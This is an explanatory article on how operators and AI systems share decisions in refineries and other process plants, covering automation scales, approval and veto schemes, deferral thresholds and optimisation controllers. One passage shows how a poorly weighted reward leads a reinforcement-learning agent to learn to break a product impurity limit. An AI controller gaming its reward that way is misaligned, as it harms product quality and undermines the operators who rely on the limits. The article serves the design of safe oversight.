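# Shared human-AI decisions in process optimisation and maintenance planning

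## What shared decisions and conditional automation mean in an industrial plant

In shared decision-making in an industrial plant, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision, and each can change its outcome. It often comes with conditional automation, which acts by itself only while stated conditions hold and otherwise hands the task to a person or switches to a safe fallback. Both ideas matter most in continuous-process plants such as refineries, chemical works, gas plants and power stations, where material flows day and night. AI systems there help decide how to run the process now and when to repair the equipment.

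A distillation column in a refinery is a tall vessel that separates a hot liquid mixture by boiling point. An AI system reads about two hundred measurements from one such column and calculates that it would use less steam if the temperature near the bottom were two degrees lower. The operator, who runs the process from the control room, knows that a crew outside is about to switch feed pumps, which will unsettle the column for an hour. No sensor has picked this up. She lowers the temperature by one degree and leaves the second degree until the afternoon.

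On the same site, a model uses vibration data from a compressor to estimate the remaining useful life of one bearing, which is the time before it stops doing its job. The estimate is six weeks. The planner, who decides which maintenance jobs the crews do and when, has his next shutdown in nine weeks, and a new bearing takes four weeks to arrive. He orders the part and books an inspection for the weekend. If the inspectors find little wear, the bearing replacement waits for the shutdown.

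Both cases are invented but ordinary. They differ most in pace. The operator has minutes to decide, and she can see from the column within the hour whether the change worked. The planner has days to decide, but if he replaces the bearing early, he may never learn how long it would have lasted.

### The layers of a plant

How much an AI system can do in a plant depends on where engineers connect it to the controls. The controls are in layers, and the fast lower layers take their targets from the slower ones above.

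The bottom layer consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, flow and level, and the valves, pumps and heaters that change them. The basic controllers form the next layer. Each one holds a single measurement at a setpoint, its target value. About once a second, or faster, it compares the two and moves a valve according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how quickly it is changing. A big refinery has thousands of these control loops, which the operator watches on the control system's screens.

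A basic controller works independently of the others, even though adding steam at the bottom of a column, for example, disturbs the pressure at the top. Advanced process control coordinates these controllers, usually with a mathematical model of how a dozen or more setpoints affect one another's measurements. Every minute or so, it predicts the next stretch of operation, calculates a series of small setpoint changes that would keep every measurement within limits, makes the first change, and then recalculates from fresh readings. The optimiser sits above advanced process control and typically runs every hour or every few hours. It uses prices, feed quality and equipment limits to calculate the operating targets that would earn the most or burn the least fuel, then passes them down.

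An AI system can do the work of either upper layer or run alongside them. In advisory mode, it only displays a recommendation, and a person must act for anything to change. In closed-loop mode, it writes its decisions directly to the control system.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers keep it separate from the plant's other controls so that a fault in the optimiser, or in an AI system that has replaced it, cannot disable the protection. The safety system does not measure how well the AI is performing, since a column can waste steam or foul its heat exchangers for weeks without coming close to triggering a shutdown.

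Maintenance runs through a different system, a database of equipment, job histories, spare parts and work orders. A prediction about a bearing changes nothing in the plant until a person or software turns it into a work order and a crew starts the job. This slow process gives the planner a chance to intervene. When an AI writes to the controllers every few minutes, the operator has no such pause unless the designers build one in.

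### Grading the automation

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people control remote vehicles and manipulators under the sea with a computer's help. Their ten levels, in paraphrase, run as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
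4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only when asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program finds reason to.
10. The computer acts and leaves the person out.

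The decision about the column was at level 4. The AI recommended a change of two degrees, and the operator chose one degree. At level 6, the AI would have made the full two-degree change if she had been on the telephone to the pump crew.

A single scale of automation levels grades the choice and the action, but not how the person got her information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They cared about what gets automated because automation changes what people do and can burden them with new coordination work, so choosing what to automate also shapes the job that remains.

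In these terms, acquiring and analysing information is almost fully automatic in the compressor case, while deciding and acting are almost fully manual. The planner has formal authority over the decision, but he knows the bearing's condition only through the model, so he has little independent basis for disagreeing with it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. The tool presents evidence for and against a range of possible actions, whereas a conventional advisory system offers one recommendation to accept or reject. GridOptions automates much of the analysis but deliberately leaves the decision to the human operator. Operators in a chemical plant face much the same problem of judging advice under time pressure.

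For nuclear sites there is a shorter and more recent scale. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, has four levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies data or insight, with no suggested action | Interprets it and decides |
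| Advice | Suggests actions | Reviews them and must actively accept |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator or changing one parameter up to a preset limit | Keeps some oversight and can intervene or veto |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across interdependent systems | Probably has only limited oversight |

Adelard classes predictive maintenance as advice, which fits the bearing example. It sees risk even at the lowest level, since an information system can omit something critical or present a biased selection, and those faults are much harder for an operator to spot than a plainly wrong number.

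The optimiser is harder to classify. A closed-loop system that adjusts twelve setpoints, each within a fixed band, looks like limited control because of the bands, but the setpoints affect one another, which makes it look more like full autonomy. Adelard concedes that real systems may not match a single level. It also says that bounded optimisation could be tolerable even when the AI is wrong, provided somebody shows that every possible combination of values within the range is safe. Twelve setpoints with only ten positions each give a trillion combinations, too many to test one by one, so engineers would have to reason about whole regions of operation. Adelard recommends that work on assurance start with the levels up to limited control and leave full autonomy until later.

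People also use three looser labels for the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must make or confirm each decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, for which tasks and within what limits, and can withdraw it. More than one label can apply in the same plant. The operator may be on the loop for the column during her shift, while the production manager who allowed closed-loop mode, and can end it, is in command.

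### A term borrowed from cars

The term "conditional automation" comes from driving. SAE International (2021), a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its document J3016, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises the system. At Level 3, called "conditional driving automation", the system does all the driving within stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and checks whether those conditions still hold. When they are about to lapse, or when the system detects a fault in itself, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop without human help.

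Under the standard, the person at Level 3 "need not supervise" the system but must be receptive to the request. SAE International explains receptivity with the example of a fire alarm, which people can notice ringing without having monitored it beforehand.

Active oversight, which plant owners usually promise, means following the system's behaviour, checking it, and being able to intervene in time to change the outcome. In SAE's scheme, this is much closer to what the driver does at Level 2. A plant that combines conditional automation with active oversight therefore has Level 3 automation, which enforces its own limits, and operators with the duties of a Level 2 driver. The two are compatible, provided the plant owner doesn't assume that conditional automation relieves the operator of watching.

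Conditional automation has critics even in road driving. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, derived an optimal design for the request to intervene and concluded from it that the Level 3 definition is incomplete. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3 conditional automated driving safe*, argue that SAE's terminology leaves out the human side of the transition. A driver can fail to respond, and at 120 km/h a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds. SAE's 2021 text does describe a separate vehicle function, though, that stops the car if the person stays unresponsive for long.

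Drivers may not behave as the definition allows, either. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put professional driving assessors in the back of a car in real Dutch traffic jams, with dummy controls and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver drove. The researchers told the assessors that they could take their eyes off the road while the "system" was active. The eight whose recordings were usable generally kept monitoring anyway, and anticipated trouble before any request to take over. This is only mildly encouraging for active oversight, because the assessors were experts on a single outing of two or three hours, and having to speak their thoughts aloud probably helped to keep their minds on the road. The result may not carry over to plant operators on a night shift after months of smooth running.

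### What each reading asks of a shift

If the plant adopted the driving definition as it stands, the operator could write permits for the maintenance crews, deal with another unit or eat lunch while the AI runs the column. She would have to hear the alarm, understand the situation quickly and be competent to take over. The system would have to do most of the monitoring, and detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for her to take over. One operator could then cover more units, which is much of the attraction for a plant owner.

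In active oversight, the operator does some of that other work but returns to the column throughout the shift. She checks which setpoints the AI has moved and whether its reasons make sense given what the crews outside are doing, and she watches for slow drift that has not set off an alarm. This takes time and limits how many units she can look after. A plant owner who cuts staff because the system runs itself, and then cites the operator's vigilance as a safeguard, is counting the same hours as both labour saved and time spent on oversight.

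There is a fair case for using the driving definition in a plant. Processes are usually slower than cars, and if the AI stops, the basic controllers can often hold the last setpoints while the operator works out what is happening. The definition also makes more realistic demands on operators' attention. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and telling them to pay attention does not give them more to attend to. Adelard adds that AI systems process so much data that an operator cannot systematically verify their results.

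The case against it seems stronger, at least with present systems. Level 3 relies on a machine that can detect when it is failing. As Adelard points out, engineers usually specify an AI component by broad goals, so failure is often not clearly defined, and a system cannot reliably raise an alarm about something nobody has defined. The AI may also be wrong well inside its permitted range, where no condition has lapsed to trigger a handover. The slowness of the process then puts the operator at a disadvantage, because a poor setting can do damage for days before any measurement looks odd. A plant also has no equivalent of the hard shoulder, since shutting down a refinery unit takes hours and restarting it is one of the crew's riskier tasks.

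Someone has to monitor the automation, even though monitoring is hard to do well and nobody can check everything. Researchers have long looked for an arrangement between manual control and full automation, and some proposed that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and so more aware of what was going on. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several divisions of work between person and computer in a dynamic control task. A plant owner faces three practical questions. How should the person and the AI share each decision, given that the person may know about the pump crew and the AI has data from two hundred sensors? What will keep the operator's oversight active after months in which nothing has gone wrong? Who is responsible when a joint decision turns out badly?

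## How authority over a decision is divided

An operator and an AI can share control of a distillation column because authority over a decision consists of at least six powers: to start it, generate the options, choose among them, block the choice, carry it out and reverse it. Designers can give each power to a different party, and they sometimes do so without noticing. When the operator accepted only one degree of the two-degree change that the AI recommended, the AI had started the decision and produced the only option on the screen, but she made the choice, carried it out and could have reversed it an hour later.

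The power to start a decision is the easiest to overlook. If nobody set up the AI to look for fouling in a heat exchanger, it never makes a proposal about fouling, and the operator's full right of veto doesn't help. The power to generate options also shapes the decision. An operator who sees a single recommendation has to think of any better course herself, whereas a tool like GridOptions gives her several to weigh.

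The powers to block and reverse a decision last only for a limited time. An operator can put a setpoint back, but the off-specification product already sent to the tank stays there. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Last Time To Decide" for every action on a power grid, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. The same calculation applies to the compressor bearing. If the bearing has an estimated six weeks of life left and delivery takes four, the planner has two weeks to order the part, less the time it takes to fit it. If the estimate is right, an approval in week three comes too late to prevent the failure.

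Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. They write about software agents rather than plants, and define five roles for the user, in order of decreasing control: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's work and take over at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action, and an observer has a log and an emergency off-switch.

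Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use "human-in-the-loop" for systems where the AI decides and people guide or correct it, which is nearly the opposite of the usual control-room meaning. They reserve "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where the person decides and the AI assists. Which term fits depends on how much of the work is being considered. In manufacturing, they would automate the detection of known defects, with inspectors confirming corrections if needed, but leave quality strategy to people. Similarly, holding a refinery column's temperature is a well-defined job, but the broader decision of how hard to push the column in the week before a shutdown is not.

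### Five ways to share a decision

The AI can start a decision and generate options under any of the common schemes. They differ in what happens next.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who can block | Who carries it out | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Person, from what the AI offers | Person, by not accepting | AI or person, after acceptance | Person |
| Veto period | AI | Person, until time runs out | AI | Person |
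| Act and report | AI | Nobody in advance | AI | Person, after the report |
| AI as checker | Person | Nobody, since the AI only warns | Person | Person |
| Separate variables | Each party for its own | Neither for the other's, unless designers add it | Each party | Each party |

Under approval, the AI proposes a change, which takes effect only if the operator accepts it. DNV's *Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration for Trustworthy and Responsible Industrial AI* gives an invented example in which an AI system warns Anna, a senior grid operator, of a heavily loaded line during a snowstorm and recommends shifting load to neighbouring lines. She validates the advice and authorises it "in seconds", and the system carries it out almost at once. DNV presents this as a success, but an operator can check very little in a few seconds, and the events described would be the same if Anna had accepted the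 advice without checking it.

Approval typically fails by becoming what Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping", which they expect to get worse as users disengage. A high volume of proposals makes this likely. An AI that produces a proposal every five minutes gives an operator 144 to review in a twelve-hour shift, which would take nearly two and a half hours at a minute each. Proposals can also go out of date. If the operator accepts one twenty minutes after the AI calculated it, conditions in the column may have changed, so proposals need an expiry time.

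With a veto period, the AI announces what it will do, waits, and goes ahead unless the operator objects. This takes less of her time, but silence counts as consent, whatever the reason for it. The period must also end before the Last Time To Decide. Suppose a pressure rise needs correcting within eight minutes and the correction takes five to work. That leaves three minutes for a veto, and a trip to the permit office takes longer than that. If a wrong change would do more harm than a missed one, silence should count as refusal, which means the scheme again requires the operator's approval.

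A veto can also be a mistake. Adelard points out that the first steps of an AI's plan may look so unusual that a supervisor mistakes them for a failure and intervenes. For example, if the plan is to raise steam briefly and then cut it, an operator who sees the steam rise may stop the sequence at the worst point. The operator therefore needs to see the whole plan before the veto period begins.

These two schemes have older names. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a preprint by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call approval "management by consent" and the veto arrangement "management by exception". They found that the literature overwhelmingly recommends one or the other, and warns against automating every task that a machine could do. In their description of management by exception, though, the automation acts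 and informs the operator, who then has a set time to intervene. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the veto comes before the action. Plant procedures should specify whether the operator intervenes before or after a change is made, because stopping a change and undoing it are different jobs.

When the AI acts first and reports afterwards, the person can still reverse a decision but can no longer block it. Mussi and colleagues describe a railway version in which the system detects problems, reschedules trains and executes the new plan, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as priorities or delay thresholds. The supervisors' authority shifts from individual decisions to the criteria behind them, which can be sensible when decisions are frequent and low-stakes.

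Reviewing an AI's decisions through its reports fails when a bad decision produces a report that looks fine. Adelard notes that a wrong but highly plausible output may leave no distinguishable symptom. In a process column, forty small setpoint changes might each look reasonable but together leave the column with no room to absorb a disturbance. A list of the changes would hide this, but a plot of the total movement since the start of the shift would show it. Adelard also wants users to be able to roll back to a trusted state. This is difficult in a process plant because the settings that were right six hours ago may be wrong for the current feed.

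The roles can also be reversed, so that the person decides and the AI checks. This is attractive because the person forms a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. In a medical example from Natarajan and colleagues, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and the AI suggests that she reconsider because the patient has diabetes. She may answer that relieving acute pain matters more, or she may change the prescription if she had not known about the diabetes. Adelard sees a similar use in nuclear operations, where an alert on any discrepancy between operator and AI could reduce wrong decisions, particularly in complex, frequent or monotonous tasks.

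False alarms are the usual problem when a checker reviews an operator's decisions. If an operator gets 2% of her decisions wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, a thousand decisions will produce 18 useful alerts and 98 false ones. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore an AI sensor with many false positives, even when the alarm is genuine. A checker that relies on the same faulty sensor as the operator will also miss the mistakes that sensor causes.

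Finally, each party can control its own variables. In a distillation column, for example, the AI can set the steam and the reflux (the condensed liquid that returns to the top of the column) while the operator sets the feed rate. Dickerson and colleagues describe a clear division of duties after a tube ruptures in a reactor's steam generator. The protection system shuts down the reactor, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows the procedure for isolating the damaged generator, while natural circulation keeps cooling the fuel without anyone's help.

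Authority is harder to divide in a column because the variables affect one another. For example, the operator raises the feed, the AI adds steam to compensate, the pressure rises, and she cuts the feed to lower it. Each has acted correctly on its own variables, but neither is responsible for how they interact. Under one framework in the review by Dickerson and colleagues, people should be able to see what the other agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the column, the operator would need to see how the AI will respond to a feed change before she makes it.

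### Fixed and shifting divisions

A plant can keep a fixed division of authority or change it as workload or risk changes. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 papers, 111 of which discussed how to keep people in the loop. They report that all 111 advocated a dynamic division over a static one and presented evidence for it, citing awareness, workload, retained skills and smoother transfers of control.

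This unanimity is somewhat suspect because the review counts what papers recommend and does not pool effect sizes. About 39% of its sources were purely qualitative and about 24% quantitative. People who design adaptive schemes are also probably more likely to write about them than people who tried one and abandoned it. The case for shifting authority is plausible, but it has been tested less well in working control rooms than the count suggests.

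Researchers also disagree about what should trigger a shift in authority. Some would use the person's performance or physiological signals, others the number of tasks or their arrival rate, and a few the uncertainty of the task. In one assembly experiment that Dickerson and colleagues describe, software tracked completion times and errors, gave the robot more of the work when the human assembler slowed or made errors, and returned to the original split once performance recovered.

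In a process plant, an overloaded operator is a reason to give tasks to the AI, but an unfamiliar and uncertain situation is a reason to give them to the operator. A serious upset can create both problems, because alarms flood the screens while the column enters conditions that the AI's training data hardly covers. A trigger based on workload alone would give the AI more authority just when its advice is least reliable. A better rule would move only routine tasks to the AI, such as logging or controlling a stable neighbouring unit, and free the operator to handle the upset.

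Most of the papers recommend letting the operator start any change in who decides, partly to avoid surprises. This is reasonable, though it gives a busy operator one more decision to make. As a compromise, engineers can set thresholds for the change beforehand, using task analysis and simulation. These are less responsive than live monitoring of the operator, but she can learn them and know when the division will change. Regulatory guidance also needs to improve. An earlier evaluation that Dickerson and colleagues cite found that the Commission's human-factors guidance did not adequately cover triggering conditions and changing operator roles.

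In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose a way to test a shifting division of authority before anyone builds it. They run a computer simulation of human cognition and extract from it a simplified model of how a person responds. They then treat the interaction as a game and check whether the automation can keep the system safe whatever the modelled person does. If it can't, the designers refine the human model or give the automation more actions. In a car, the automation might give a gentle alert when it detects inattention early, then apply emergency braking if the driver does not respond.

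The guarantee covers only people who behave like the model. The researchers tested the method on a simplified driving scenario, without the refinement loop, so it is far from proven for use in a refinery. For anyone designing an adaptive scheme, it still raises the useful question of how much the automation must be able to detect about the operator before it can safely change her responsibilities.

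### When the AI should pass a case to a person

Often the AI has a decision ready and must only choose whether to act on it or pass the case to the operator. A simple comparison of the costs of these two options determines which it should do.

Let C be the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review, including the operator's time and any delay. Let p_AI be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong in this particular case, and p_H the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. If the AI acts alone, the expected loss is p_AI × C. If it defers, the expected loss is r + p_H × C. Deferring is cheaper when

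(p_AI − p_H) × C > r

or, rearranged, when p_AI > p_H + r/C.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 20,000 euros (C), a review costs 100 euros (r), and reviewed decisions are wrong 2% of the time. Then r/C is 0.5%, and the AI should defer whenever its own chance of error (p_AI) is above 2.5%. Deferring has an expected cost of 500 euros, including the errors that remain after review. If p_AI is 6%, acting alone has an expected cost of 1,200 euros, so deferring saves 700. If p_AI is 1.5%, acting alone has an expected cost of 300 euros, so deferring adds 200.

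Review is beneficial only when the operator's error rate, p_H, is lower than the AI's, p_AI. In the 6% case, p_H may rise if the operator is also handling alarms from two other units. At 5.5%, the review saves 100 euros and costs 100. At 6%, it saves nothing and still costs 100 euros. The same loss occurs in a calm control room if the operator accepts every AI recommendation, because p_H then equals p_AI.

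Deferrals can also overload the operator, because each case the AI passes on leaves her less time for the others. A cautious threshold that sends her sixty cases a shift may therefore raise p_H for all sixty. If she can review only twenty properly, the AI should pass on the twenty with the largest expected saving. For the rest, the plant has to choose between letting the AI act and using a safe fallback, such as holding the last setpoints.

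*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) applies this idea to machines that classify patterns and may decline to classify a doubtful one. Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of the best answer falls below a threshold set by the costs of errors and rejections. Every rejection has the same cost, whoever handles the case. If that cost is 500 euros in the example above (100 for the review and 400 for the errors it misses), Chow's rule gives the same 2.5%.

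A fixed penalty for deferring does not reflect that people are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced "learning to defer", in which the model takes account of the weaknesses of the person who will receive the case and any information that person has but the model lacks. This means p_H varies from case to case. An AI might keep a difficult calculation that the operator would do no better, but pass on an easier-looking one when the operator knows, and the AI does not, that the crew is switching pumps that day. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train the predictor and the deferral rule together. Their method treats "defer" as one more output and learns from examples that include the expert's answers.

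Plants rarely have many such examples. With a true error rate of 2%, five hundred reviewed decisions contain about ten errors, and the statistical uncertainty on the rate is roughly 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the whole margin r/C of 0.5 points in the example. It is also hard to know which decisions were wrong, because nobody sees how the column would have run under the setting that the operator rejected.

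More recent work on control rooms and agents is relevant to the terms of the inequality, though it does not state the inequality itself. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power-grid assistants that alerts the operator in advance when confidence in the available actions is low, so that the operator does not have to take over after losing track of the situation. The Last Time To Decide adds a deadline, because deferring a case is useful only if enough time remains to review it and act. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. An AI that underestimates C will keep cases it should have passed on, even if it estimates its own chance of error well.

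### The trouble with confidence scores

Applying the rule requires a value of p_AI for the specific case rather than an average. A system that is wrong 1.5% of the time overall may be wrong 1% of the time on ordinary days and 10% after a change of crude oil. Engineers usually estimate this from the confidence score that many models produce with each output. The rule works as intended only if that score is calibrated, meaning that of all the cases given a 3% chance of error, about 3% turn out wrong.

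Small calibration errors are expensive near the threshold. If the system estimates its chance of error at 2% when the true figure is 4%, it stays below the 2.5% threshold and acts without review. The expected loss is 800 euros, while a review would have cost 500. An overconfident system repeats this mistake in every similar case without the operator seeing it.

Adelard objects to more than poor calibration. It describes such a confidence value as "at best an approximation that should not be interpreted as a probability", and rules it out as a basis for reliability calculations. Developers may train the model to produce the value, derive it from the strength of the output signal, or measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. An output can be strong and stable and still be wrong. The value also comes from the component whose reliability is in doubt, or depends on its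 outputs, so a fault can corrupt both the output and the confidence value.

A deferral rule matters most when inputs are unlike the training data, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that try to detect such inputs.

Engineers therefore cannot put a raw score into the formula, but they can still use it, only to rank cases. They can sort past decisions into bands by score, measure how often the decisions in each band were wrong, and set the threshold from those rates. They have to repeat this when the model, the feed or the sensors change, and the rates are still a poor guide to conditions missing from the records. This method may be good enough for deciding who checks a two-degree change in temperature, but not for supporting a safety claim.

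A plant can also refer a decision to the operator for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence score: a crew has an open work permit on the unit, two sensors disagree, the feed is outside the tested range, or the decision is consequential enough that a person should always see it. These triggers are crude, but they still work when the model is overconfident. The operator also needs the power to open a case for review herself, because no deferral rule will catch every error the AI makes with high confidence.

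### What a real share requires of the person

An operator can have formal authority over a decision and still contribute nothing to it. Her review is worthwhile only if her probability of error, p_H, is clearly lower than the AI's, p_AI, and that depends on her circumstances as much as on her judgement.

The operator needs information that the AI lacks. Mussi and colleagues describe railway staff who check the AI's rescheduling plans against operational priorities and context that the system does not contain. The pump crew supplied this kind of information for the column. If the operator has only a minute to look at the same two hundred measurements that the AI has already processed, she has little to add. Calling the field crew is often a better check than reading the AI's explanation, which may help her follow the calculation but comes from the same data. Adelard also considers current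 explanation methods unable to show meaningfully why a model produced a given output.

Operators' time and competence are harder to protect, because plant owners often hope to save on both. Adelard asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to spot wrong information, given that one motive for buying AI may be to raise throughput or employ less skilled, cheaper staff. It also expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

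DNV warns that human judgement suffers from bias and inconsistency, for instance through fatigue or mood, and calls it "both risky and ethically questionable" to make people the last line of defence against AI failures. Stress and time pressure make errors more likely, and both are common in the cases that reach a last line of defence. Having the right to the final say does not improve the decision, so plant owners should give that right to people who are in a position to use it well.

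The operator must also be free to refuse without penalty. Few plants would punish an override openly, and the pressure to accept is usually smaller and more regular. Accepting takes one click, while refusing requires a written reason and a conversation with the production manager, and a monthly report lists every override as "lost savings". An operator who has had to defend three refusals will probably accept the fourth proposal. Recording reasons is still worthwhile because they are the best evidence of what the AI is missing, but the plant should ask for only a few words, review a sample of acceptances as well as refusals, and tolerate some refusals that turn out to be wrong. The operator who held back the second degree until the afternoon lost the plant a few hours of steam savings, which would look like a mistake in a monthly report unless somebody had also recorded the pump change.

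## Process optimisation, from recommended settings to direct control

A recommendation, such as running a distillation column two degrees cooler, comes from a calculation that repeats throughout the day. Software checks the measurements, a model predicts the effect of other settings, and an optimiser picks the most profitable settings within the operating limits. Then the operator accepts the change or the system writes it to the controllers, and later measurements show whether it worked. What the operator can see and change differs considerably between these steps.

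### One optimisation cycle

The cycle starts with the raw readings. Software discards values that are impossible or frozen and compares the rest with one another. Whatever enters a column has to leave it or build up inside, so if the meters show 100 tonnes an hour of feed and only 97 tonnes of product, either a meter is wrong or the column is filling up. The software can wait for the column to settle, or it can use data reconciliation, which spreads the missing three tonnes over the meters and corrects the least reliable ones most. The operator can see which readings the software has flagged and can take a bad sensor out of the calculation, type in a laboratory value or send a technician to look. The corrections to readings that passed are easier to miss, because they are small and happen every time.

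Next, the model estimates what would happen at other settings. Suppose the bottom of the column is at 150°C (all the figures for this column are invented). Each degree of cooling saves 0.4 tonnes of steam an hour, worth 12 euros at 30 euros a tonne. It also leaves more light material in the bottom product, raising the impurity from its current 0.6% by 0.15 percentage points per degree. The customer accepts up to 1.0%, and the engineers have set the optimiser's limit at 0.9% to leave a margin. The operator can see the predictions and later compare them with what happened, but changing the model is normally an engineer's job.

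The optimiser then solves a constrained problem. In a simple form, it chooses the setpoints u that maximise

J(u) = Σ p_i F_i(u, d) − Σ c_j E_j(u, d)

subject to

y = f(u, d)

y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

|u − u_0| ≤ Δ

J is the profit per hour. F_i is the flow of product i and p_i its price, while E_j is the consumption of raw material or energy j and c_j its cost. The letter d stands for everything that affects the column but the optimiser can't set, such as feed composition and weather. The first condition is the model f, which predicts the results y (temperatures, pressures, purity) from the setpoints. The next two keep the results and setpoints within their permitted ranges, and the last limits how far a setpoint may move from its present value, u_0, in one cycle. A plant owner who only wants to save energy can minimise the second sum alone, but must add a minimum output to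 the constraints, because otherwise the optimal solution is to shut the plant down.

In the example, u is the bottom temperature. Lowering it always saves steam, so the optimiser lowers it as far as the impurity limit allows, which is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.15 = 2 degrees. This saves 24 euros an hour. The impurity limit is the active constraint, the one that stops the optimiser from going further. Raising it by 0.1 points would allow another two-thirds of a degree and save another 8 euros an hour. If the operator's screen shows the active constraint and the value of relaxing it, she knows why the optimiser stopped at two degrees and which limit she may soon be asked to relax.

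She can usually tighten a limit herself, and cutting Δ to one degree for an hour would have produced the smaller move she wanted. The pump change belongs in d, but no sensor measures it, so the model leaves it out. Prices are harder for her to correct because they tend to come from a commercial department. If the steam price in the program is a year old, every recommendation is slightly off, with no sign of the error in the control room.

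The engineers limit the speed of a change as well as its size. They might allow half a degree every quarter of an hour, so the two-degree change takes four moves over 45 minutes, and the operator can stop it partway. The problem also needs the absolute bounds u_min and u_max, because moves of half a degree every quarter of an hour can add up to 48 degrees in a day.

In advisory mode, the operator then accepts or rejects the move. In closed-loop mode, the system changes the setpoint itself. The operator sees the change on her screen and can take back the controller, after which she sets the temperature.

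The last step is to compare the result with the prediction. If the laboratory finds 0.95% impurity after the change instead of the predicted 0.9%, the model may underestimate the effect of cooling, or the feed may have changed. The operator can restore the earlier settings or tighten the limit while an engineer finds the cause. The check has to cover purity as well as steam, because the energy report would show a saving even if the product got worse.

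### Planning with a model, learning by trial

Choosing 148°C leaves open how to get there, which is the job of advanced process control. Its usual method, model-predictive control, looks for the sequence of moves that minimises

Σ (y_k − y_target)² + λ Σ (Δu_k)²

without breaking a limit. Here y_k is the predicted measurement k steps ahead, y_target is the value to reach, and Δu_k is the move at that step. The weight λ sets the price of moving, so a high λ gives slow, gentle changes and a low one gives quick, nervous ones.

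The operator's screen can show the controller's plan, including the predicted temperature in twenty minutes, the limits the process is predicted to reach and the controller's next moves. If she narrows a limit, she sees a new plan a minute later. An engineer can also inspect the model, which in the common linear version is a set of response curves. One curve might show that an extra tonne of steam an hour raises the bottom temperature by 2.5 degrees over forty minutes. The curves describe the column as it was when the engineers tested it, so they become less accurate as heat exchangers foul and feeds change.

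In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial, normally in a simulator because trial and error on a live refinery would be ruinous. NVIDIA, the chip company, describes the procedure for its Raptor agents, which train on a process simulator from the software firm AVEVA. At each step the agent acts, the simulator works out the new state of the process, and the agent gets a reward that depends on whether things got better or worse. Over many repetitions, an agent of this kind learns to maximise

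r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward after t steps and γ, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, a function that takes the current measurements and returns an action, and engineers can install that policy in the plant's control system. NVIDIA promises faster recovery from upsets than a manual operator achieves, and shorter start-ups and shutdowns.

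The designers have to get the reward right. Suppose they credit the agent with its steam savings in euros and deduct 50 euros an hour for each percentage point of impurity above the limit. If one more degree of cooling saves 12 euros an hour and adds 0.15 points of impurity, which costs 7.50, the agent learns to break the limit. The limit holds only if the deduction exceeds 80 euros an hour per point. Model-predictive controllers with soft limits can have the same flaw, but an engineer can read the limit and its penalty in the problem the controller solves. In a learned policy, the limit may exist only as a tendency in the agent's behaviour.

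An operator can see a learned policy's current action and the readings it used. Engineers can also run the policy in the simulator to see how it would respond to, for example, a colder feed. But the policy contains no forecast or list of active constraints, and its thousands of internal numbers mean little to a reader. To show the operator the policy's next few moves, designers have to simulate them, and the result is only as good as the simulator. Designers can put fixed bounds on the output of either kind of controller, and for a learned policy those bounds may be the only part the operator can fully check.

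### Deployments so far

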